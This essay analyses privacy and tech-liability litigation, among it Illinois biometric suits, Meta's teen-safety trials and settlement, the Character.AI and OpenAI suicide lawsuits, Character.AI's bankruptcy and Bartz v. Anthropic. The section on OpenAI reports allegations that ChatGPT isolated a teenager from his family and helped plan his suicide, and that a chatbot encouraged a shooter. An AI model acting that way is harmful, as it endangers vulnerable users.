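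Arbitration clauses block more Illinois claims than standing does. About 35,000 people who owned Samsung devices filed individual arbitration claims over its photo software. Samsung refused to pay about $4 million in initial fees, and the American Arbitration Association closed the cases. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit overturned an order that would have made Samsung arbitrate and pay. Facebook's terms sent disputes to court, so its users did not face this obstacle.

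### The 2024 cut to damages

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company breaks the state's biometric privacy law every time it scans someone without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain that used fingerprints to let staff see their pay records, estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion for 9,500 employees. Someone who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year makes 2,500 scans in five years, for which the employer would owe $2.5 million at $1,000 a scan.

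The only Illinois class case that a jury had decided by then led to a smaller award. In 2022 the jury found that BNSF, a railway, had recklessly scanned the fingerprints of 45,600 truck drivers, and damages of $5,000 per driver came to $228 million. The judge ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. The clerk with 2,500 scans can now claim $1,000. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit applied the limit to older cases in April 2026.

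Filings fell by 65% between 2024 and 2025. Legal Newsline (2026) reports that new class actions were at their lowest level in at least eight years and that settlements fell sharply. Some of the drop may reflect employers who began asking for consent, since thousands of them had watched others get sued. But employers had the same reason to comply in 2023, when filings were still rising, so the smaller payouts probably account for most of the drop. Because lawyers bring these cases for a share of the proceeds, legislators can reduce private enforcement by reducing payouts, without abolishing the right to sue.

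The cut in penalties still seems reasonable. A $2.5 million penalty for one employee's use of a time clock has no relation to any harm, and at $1,000 a person, an employer with 500 staff would still owe $500,000.

### Who gets the money

Critics say that suits like these mostly enrich lawyers. In *Illinois biometric data law a threat to businesses*, the Illinois Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, calls for the state to repeal its law so that companies can adopt new technology without the constant threat of a lawsuit. It notes that the biometric laws of Texas, Washington and Colorado allow no private suits. It also cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that tort payouts in Illinois came to 2.1% of the state's economy in 2022, but that figure covers all torts, including car crashes and medical errors.

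The critics' better argument is about the nature of the claims. Almost all the Illinois suits are class actions alleging that a company skipped the required notices and consent, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker*, and few plaintiffs can show that anyone misused their data. Supporters answer that the law exists to require consent, because people can't replace a fingerprint as they can a leaked password.

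The lawyers' share varies considerably. In the Facebook case they received $97.5 million, or 15% of the $650 million settlement. Judge James Donato had refused to approve an earlier settlement of $550 million, which led to the additional $100 million for the class. About one class member in five filed a claim, and those whose claims succeeded got just under $400 each. Most of the people whose faces Facebook had scanned received nothing.

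Texans received no direct payment. Their state had also hired private firms whose fees depended on the outcome, so private lawyers were involved even though the attorney general had sole control. That control let an elected official decide whether to sue, which is what Goldberg and Hansen care about most.

If the aim is to deter companies, it matters little who gets the money. A company that expects to pay $650 million has the same incentive whether its users, the state or a law firm receives it. The critics' objection matters more if the aim is to compensate people. It also matters when the lawyers' interests lead them to accept a poor deal, such as a quick payment instead of an order that would protect the class.

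### A defendant that cannot pay

Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. Several class actions followed, and a federal court in Chicago combined them. Even $1,000 for each Illinois resident in the database would have come to far more than the company was worth.

The class received a claim to 23% of Clearview's value instead of cash. Investors had valued the company at $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. The class gets paid if Clearview goes public, merges or is liquidated. A court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement, or sell the stake. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the deal in March 2025 and awarded the lawyers 39.1% of it, or about $20 million at the 2024 valuation.

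The Clearview settlement gives the people in the database a financial interest in the company that scanned their faces. If Clearview's value grows to $1 billion, their stake will be worth $230 million, and if the company fails they will get little or nothing. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement's value was so uncertain and partly because it did not restrict what Clearview could do.

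An earlier suit did restrict Clearview's business. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several Illinois groups, including organisations that help survivors of sexual violence, sued the company in state court in 2020, seeking a court order instead of damages. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide, and to stop serving Illinois police and other state agencies for five years. These groups had no claim to a share in the company, but they changed its business more than the class action did. They could do so because Illinois had a statute they could enforce and a court that would hear their case.

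A share in future profits could suit plaintiffs suing a young AI developer with a high valuation and little cash. It would make the founders and investors pay for harm that the company's cash couldn't cover. It would not help after a catastrophe, which would probably leave no profits to share.

### Google, Flo and Cambridge Analytica

Two juries in San Francisco decided large privacy class actions in the summer of 2025. In one, Google had kept collecting data on what users did in other companies' apps after they switched off a setting called "Web & App Activity". The jury awarded $425.7 million to about 98 million people, or $4.34 each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyers had asked for more than $31 billion. The jury did not find that Google had acted with malice, so it awarded no punitive damages.

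Afterwards the users asked Judge Richard Seeborg to make Google give up another $2.36 billion in profits and stop the collection. Early in 2026 he refused both requests, as well as Google's request to break up the class. The award equals about a day and a half of the 2024 profit of Alphabet, Google's parent. It seems unlikely to change a practice that Google says its privacy settings disclose, and no order requires Google to change it.

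The other case concerned Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies. Flo contained Facebook software that sent Meta information about what users entered. In August 2025, a jury found that Meta had violated a California eavesdropping statute. The jury did not set damages. The statute provides for $5,000 per violation, so every million class members could add $5 billion to what Meta owes. Google, whose software the app also used, had settled for $48 million, and Flo for $8 million.

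A *Wall Street Journal* report revealing the practice led Flo to stop sending the data to Facebook in February 2019, more than six years before the verdict. In 2021 the FTC settled with Flo and made it get users' consent before sharing health data, but collected no money. After the FTC had finished with the matter, the private plaintiffs got money from Flo and Google and established Meta's liability.

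A class-action waiver would probably have stopped both suits, but neither Google's nor Facebook's consumer terms contained one, and that choice cost both companies a great deal. Standing was a smaller problem because courts have long treated spying on private matters as an injury, but it can still defeat weaker claims. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit threw out a suit over software that had recorded a visitor's movements on a pet-supply website, because nothing she did there was embarrassing or private.

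The largest privacy award so far went to a state. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their knowledge. Meta paid the FTC $5 billion in 2019 and settled a private class action for $725 million, a quarter of which went to the lawyers. On 28 October 2026, New Mexico judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the state's residents about privacy, including after that scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The penalty comes to nearly $12,000 for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents.

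Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026) reports that the judge thought the state could have claimed nearly $220 billion and that he set interest at 15% a year. That adds $3.75 billion for each year Meta does not pay, or about $10 million a day. Meta could borrow at a much lower rate, so delaying payment by appealing would be expensive. However, an appeals court might well reduce the penalty because it is so far out of proportion to what the private class received for the whole country.

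### How the social media cases reached juries

Thousands of families and school districts, and most of the states, have sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok, alleging that they designed products that addict children. Courts gathered the suits into one federal proceeding in Oakland, under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and one state proceeding in Los Angeles.

The four procedural barriers did little to stop these cases. Depression, eating disorders and self-harm are concrete injuries, the families mostly wanted money rather than an early court order, and neither Facebook's nor YouTube's terms required arbitration. The lawyers also avoided the problem that defeated the smokers' class in *Castano* by not combining everyone's injuries into one claim. Instead, they shared discovery and experts, and each side prepared a few representative cases for trial.

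The main obstacle was Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over the companies' design choices, such as videos that play automatically and feeds that never end. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* describes how the state likewise based its case on Meta's product design and safety claims instead of users' posts.

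The first private plaintiff to win was a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the blame to Meta and the rest to YouTube. The trial judge let the verdict stand in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

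In 2025, Meta earned its $4.2 million share of that verdict about every 37 minutes, so one case could not have changed its behaviour. The threat came from the other cases, because the companies would owe $12 billion if 2,000 more plaintiffs each won as much as this one. After the other three defendants settled the next kind of test case, a Kentucky school district's claim for the cost of treating its pupils, Meta settled it too, less than four weeks before the trial date (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)).

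### New Mexico's order

New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta was a public lawsuit, though the state's lawyers included Motley Rice, a private firm whose predecessor had led much of the states' tobacco litigation. Meta moved the case to federal court within two weeks, but it was back in state court by March 2024.

In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled New Mexico residents about how safe its platforms were for children. The judge had told the jurors to count how many people under 18 would have stayed off the platform if they had known the risks. They settled on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. According to Meta's data, about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram in March 2024, so the jury apparently thought that a large minority would have stayed off. Unlike a private plaintiff,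 the state did not have to prove that Instagram had harmed any particular child.

The trials also made internal documents public. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an estimate from a Meta presentation that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram each week showed signs of problematic use. In a 2019 test, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

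Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In August he found that it had and ordered it to pay another $567 million. KANW (2026) reports that $420 million of this is for treatment. Fortune (2026) compared the total of $942 million with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The total is less than six days' profit, and Meta's share price hardly moved.

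The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico, but they were mostly ones Meta had already proposed and fell well short of what the state wanted. He agreed that endless feeds, autoplay and recommendation algorithms help make the platforms addictive, but he refused to restrict them. Section 230 and the First Amendment might forbid such restrictions, and Meta's rivals, which use the same features, were not in the case, so restricting only Meta might send its users to TikTok. He thought legislators or officials should make rules for a whole industry.

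Biedscheid's order did cover AI. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers were misusing its chatbots, although it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its other safeguards. Biedscheid found the misuse entirely predictable and ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexual conversations with the chatbots.

The judge seems to have written the order to be enforceable. He called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and refused to appoint a monitor for similar reasons. His own requirements are easier to check. For example, a human must review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours, and no one under 18 may use the two platforms for more than 90 hours a month. If Meta misses one of these targets, the state can ask him for penalties.

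The order will not be enforced soon. It covers only New Mexico and sets no general deadline for the safety features, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The attorney general expects the appeal to take months or years. Before the ruling, Meta's lawyers had warned that the company might leave the state because building separate apps for New Mexico made no economic sense (Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*).

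### The August 2026 settlement

Less than three weeks after that ruling, during a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with almost all the other states. Its agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories provides for up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers signed the main agreement the same day (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026)).

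Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) puts the guaranteed part of the settlement at about $12.7 billion over ten years. That averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit. The product changes may cost Meta more, because teenagers will see fewer of the ads it sells.

| | New Mexico's order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for teenagers | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default |
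| Night | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School hours | No push notifications | No push notifications |
| "Like" counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Recommendations | No change | A feed that is not personalised |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms |

The states obtained a change to the feed that Biedscheid had thought he could not order. A settlement can go further than a judgment because a company that consents to a restriction gives up its Section 230 and First Amendment objections to it. A judge entered the terms as an order, so the states can ask her to hold Meta in contempt if it breaks them, which they could not do if Meta had only made the promises in a company policy.

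The settlement also tries to address the competition problem. Meta will pay the remaining $5 billion or so only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar payments and restrictions, including a limit of one hour a day on each app. This gives the states a reason to press Meta's rivals. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same standard, since teenagers who reach the limit on one app move to another.

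Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for New Mexico, objected that the settlement still lets Meta define what counts as harm, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. He compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. The restrictions also depend on Meta's ability to tell who is under 18, and the main age-checking requirements do not take effect for a year.

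Private suits probably helped bring about Meta's settlement with the states. They produced evidence and a verdict, and they threatened damages that settling with the states could not remove. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from a privacy group, notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts are still pending. But only the states obtained orders about how the products work. Meta introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024, before any trial, while it faced both lawsuits and proposed legislation, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

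It is also not yet clear whether the settlement will make teenagers better off, because Meta has until about the end of December 2026 to offer the non-personalised feed and until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes.

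## What lawsuits against AI companies have achieved so far

No chatbot user has yet won a verdict like K.G.M.'s. Moen searched federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. None seems to have done so since. Families have won one important early ruling and a group of confidential settlements, while authors whose books Anthropic copied have won $1.5 billion.

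### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in the Middle District of Florida (No. 6:24-cv-01903). She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent, Alphabet. The founders had recently returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Dupré.

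The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that an app is not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had only invested in the company and sold it services. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet and one of the claims but let the rest go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas in the conversations. The families suing Meta relied on much the same distinction.

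The free-speech group FIRE argues in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Judge Conway gave the First Amendment only a cursory analysis. A defendant normally can't appeal this kind of ruling until the case ends, and this case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Conway dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finish the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The same defendants settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas (KEYT). Courts usually have to approve a settlement of a child's claim. A California probate court approved the overall settlement in July, and a referee approved the individual ones on 11 October, Moen reports. Garcia dropped her case for good on 15 October.

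The settlement terms are secret, and the companies admitted nothing, according to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The public therefore can't tell how much the families received or what discovery turned up. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), one of the Texas parents had told senators that Character.AI was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view". An arbitrator found that the company's arbitration clause did not cover one child's claims in that case, and a magistrate judge let those claims resume in court in October 2025, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The settlement came less than three months later.

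### *Raine v. OpenAI* and later suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

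Seven more suits followed that November. By October 2026, Tech Justice Law and the firms working with it had filed 16 suits against OpenAI in California's state courts, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Many are now in the coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. A trial in one of these cases would give the others a jury's view of whether a chatbot caused a death, which the Character.AI families never got.

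Bystanders must also show that OpenAI owed them a duty. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI wants the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

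States began suing chatbot companies in 2026. Kentucky sued first, filing against Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January, the day after Garcia's settlement became public (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). By 25 October, no court had ruled on Florida's suit against OpenAI or on the eight suits other states filed that month.

The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety, citing the age ratings it claimed for its app and a broken promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Some claims go well beyond chatbots, including Iowa's separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The states also quote OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states don't have to prove that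 the product caused a particular injury, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case.

### Did the suits change the products?

Both Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for teenagers while these cases were pending.

| Date | Lawsuits and officials | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line |
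| December 2024 | Texas parents sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 20 May 2025 | Conway lets *Garcia* proceed | |
| 18–25 August 2025 | Texas investigates Character.AI, and 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces parental controls on 2 September and releases them on 29 September |
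| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs the companion chatbot law | |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

OpenAI's case is better evidence that a lawsuit can change a product. The company announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. That timing leaves few other explanations, though the attorneys general had written to AI companies the day before the suit. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Newspapers covered the Raines' story the day they sued, so the effect of the legal threat can't be separated from that of the bad publicity, but much of what the newspapers printed came from the family's complaint.

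The lawsuits' effect on Character.AI is harder to determine. The company made small changes on the day Garcia sued and within days of the Texas suit. Its most important change, ending open-ended chats for minors, came a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won her ruling. By then Texas and federal officials were investigating, and more families had sued. California's new law can't fully explain the change, because it requires safeguards for minors but does not ban them from companion chatbots. The Senate bill would have banned them, but it was introduced only a day before the company's announcement, which probably took longer to plan.

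Matthew Bergman, the lawyer for several of the families, called Character.AI's age limit "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. He could have credited his lawsuits instead. The company said at the time that it was being more cautious than its peers (Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

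State officials also seem to have had an effect later. Some chatbot companies have changed their policies to prepare for investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Most likely, private suits informed the public and officials of the facts, and the combined pressure then led to the larger changes. These changes did not require a verdict. They also don't establish that fewer teenagers came to harm, since the protections, like Meta's, work only if the company can tell who is a teenager.

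### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (No. 26-11603), the day after the referee approved the families' settlements. A company in Chapter 11 keeps operating while a court supervises how it pays its debts or, as in this case, sells its assets.

Lawsuits were not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company was also losing a lot of money, according to its bankruptcy papers (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

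When a company files for bankruptcy, the most immediate effect on anyone with an unsettled claim is the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against the company. The claim then depends on "a different court, applying a different set of priorities" (Drazen 2026, *Liability, Insurance, and the Automatic Stay*). An injured person files a claim in the bankruptcy and waits. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. Injured people normally rank with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, who all get the same percentage of what the company owes them.

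A bankruptcy filing can pause a case before a judge has considered it. In May 2026 a New York judge paused a suit by voice actors who accuse Lovo, an AI voice generator, of training on their recordings. Lovo had filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks before a hearing on its motion to dismiss. Its listed assets of $245,224, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), would not pay for many expert witnesses.

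Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and models at a bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims (Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

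The sales would therefore bring in about $44.7 million in cash. The company has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Unless it has a lot of other money or good insurance, people with new injury claims will get only part of what they are owed. For example, if $10 million were left for unsecured creditors with $50 million in claims, someone with a $2 million claim would get $400,000.

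They probably can't pursue the new owner either. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows (Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)), so the app can keep operating under its new owner without the old liabilities. A buyer would pay less if it had to take on those liabilities, which would leave less money for everyone with a claim.

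Three possibilities remain for claimants:

- Google and the founders are not bankrupt, and a stay normally protects only the company that filed. Conway had already refused to dismiss Google from *Garcia*. Judges sometimes extend a stay to other defendants, though, and in an unrelated case 24 families who lost daughters in the flood at Camp Mystic in Texas had to ask a bankruptcy judge whether they could keep suing individuals (Casady (2026), in *‘Heaven’s 27’ Families Seek Clarity from Bankruptcy Court*).
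- The company's insurance may cover some injuries.
- Kentucky can probably continue its suit, because the stay has an exception for governments enforcing their laws. It could win an order, but it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy like everyone else.

The families who settled were lucky in their timing if they received the money. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before filing, but it cannot recover money paid by Google or an insurer. The settlement terms are secret, so nobody outside the case knows who paid.

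The bankruptcy is a weak deterrent because the founders, who made the early design decisions, left two years earlier with a deal from Google and will lose little from the sale.

The other dispute is over users' conversations. State attorneys general say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Giella lists 41 states and the District of Columbia among the objectors. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wants the judge to pause the sale until it is clear whether the company had the right to collect the data behind its models. A pause would cost creditors money if users left during it.

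Character.AI now says it won't transfer minors' accounts or data to the buyer. That protects their privacy, but the records may be the best evidence in a future injury case, and the company has not said whether it will keep them.

### Why authors did better than injured users

Book authors won a $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* because Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, not because it had trained on them. In July 2025 Judge Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in two of those libraries. The settlement covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, and Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files.

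The authors had a big advantage because copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. An author whose book sold 300 copies a year could not have proved $3,000 in losses. Copyright law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, the minimum was about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic had to settle or let a jury choose a figure in that range.

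Being able to sue as a class mattered just as much. Anthropic had copied every book in the same way, and its own files listed what it had downloaded, so the authors could prove the copying all at once. They had no agreement with Anthropic about their books, so the company had no arbitration clause or class-action waiver to enforce.

An injured ChatGPT user has none of these advantages. The user must prove that a defect caused the harm, rather than an existing illness or a family crisis, and probably can't join a class even if a court refuses to enforce OpenAI's class-action waiver. A jury decides the damages, so the user can't threaten the company with a statutory minimum multiplied by half a million people.

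A family's wrongful death settlement is probably worth far more than an author's $3,000. But the amount that piracy cost Anthropic is public, so every other developer can take it into account, while only the people involved in the talks know what Setzer's death cost Character.AI or Google.

*Bartz* also has limits as a model. Statutory damages did not help Raw Story, which lost on standing. Owners who had not registered their copyrights in time got nothing from the settlement, and Anthropic kept its trained models. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, the company takes in the $1.5 billion settlement amount in revenue about every eight days. The settlement gives companies a reason not to pirate books, but little new reason not to train on books they have bought.

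California's companion chatbot law borrows part of this approach. An injured user can claim actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. That could support a class action over something a company did to every user, such as failing to tell them they were talking to a machine, though a class-action waiver might still block it.

### Who holds the proof

Injured users also have trouble getting evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied disputes over AI and older automated systems and identified seven things that the company usually has and the other side lacks:

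- the model itself, or a way to run tests on it;
- the data used to train and evaluate it;
- documentation of design decisions;
- logs of how people used it;
- expertise;
- computing power;
- infrastructure, meaning the software tools for analysing such systems.

Lawyers tend to argue about the model and the data. Cen and colleagues think other resources, such as chips and engineers, matter as much, because a plaintiff who receives a model but can't afford to test it has gained little.

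An AI company can demand that a plaintiff justify a request for evidence while the company itself controls the evidence that would justify it. This problem has been called the "privatization of proof".

One example is a DNA program called TrueAllele, which estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a murder defendant in California asked to see the source code. The court refused, partly because published studies already described the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code. It noted that the program's developer, who was also a prosecution witness, had written six of the seven published studies.

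Unlike Chubbs's lawyers, Pickett's could point to FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. Someone had audited FST's code and found that it left out certain weak parts of the DNA evidence, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have learned this from the published description. The code was available only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. That order made Pickett's own success in getting evidence possible, but in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues found, the court did not order disclosure.

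These were mostly criminal cases, where defendants have narrower rights to discovery than the parties to a civil suit, so injured chatbot users may do better at getting evidence. They also often still have the conversation on their phone or computer. But a transcript doesn't show why the chatbot answered as it did, how often it gave similar answers to others, or whether engineers had warned about it. The company may also have retired the model by the time a case reaches discovery.

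Some plaintiffs have survived a motion to dismiss without examining the algorithm they are suing over. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families allege that an algorithm overruled doctors and cut off older patients' care after they left the hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool only guided its staff. Some of the families' claims went forward because the insurer's own policies promised that physicians would make these decisions. Press reports put the tool's error rate at about 90%, but that figure comes from denials that patients appealed, so the rate for all decisions may be much lower.

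Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. The judge would first ask whether the plaintiff can't prove the claim without more access but could with the company's level of access. The judge would then compare two ratios:

benefit of the requested access ÷ risk to the company ≥ benefit of the minimum access ÷ risk to the company

The minimum access is what the plaintiff needs to reproduce the basic elements of the claim. The benefit is what it would cost the plaintiff to obtain the same thing independently, and the risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. The company could also offer a substitute that would serve the plaintiff equally well.

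Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family wants to test the retired chatbot their son used. Letting them send it test messages would save them the $5 million cost of building a substitute, with a 1% risk of exposing secrets worth $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000. The ratio of benefit to expected loss is 50. A full copy of the model might be worth $500 million to them, but a 10% risk of a leak costing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million. That ratio is only 2.5, so the request would fail. Anonymised records of similar conversations might be worth $3 million to them, with an expected loss of $50,000. That ratio is 60, so the request would pass.

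The test would give plaintiffs a minimum level of access, since a request for only that much always passes the second step. But no one could measure these quantities with much confidence, and the company knows far more about the risks than the judge does. Judges already weigh the value of evidence against the burden of producing it, so the most useful part of the test is probably the rule that confidentiality alone can't defeat a request.

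### A suit against slowing down

Private lawsuits can also discourage caution. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had illegally coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The companies' leaders had publicly supported a slowdown for safety. The subscribers argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly cheat their customers, just as they would by agreeing to raise prices.

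Antitrust law gives the subscribers some help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If AI companies did agree with each other to delay new models, good intentions might not protect them. Plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, plus lawyers' fees.

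But the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), alleging that competitors behaved alike isn't enough, and chief executives who give similar speeches may share an opinion without having agreed on anything. Companies may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition, so a joint call for legislation is probably protected. The subscribers will have trouble showing that development slowed, and even more trouble putting a dollar value on the models they didn't get.

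Subscribers who sue have a simpler argument for standing than the nonprofits suing to halt AI development, because they are alleging an ordinary financial loss when they say a $20 monthly plan was worth less than it should have been.

Even if the suit fails, it could discourage AI companies from making joint safety commitments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A company lawyer who reads the complaint is more likely to agree with Amodei and advise against any joint commitment until a judge rules or the government grants the waiver.
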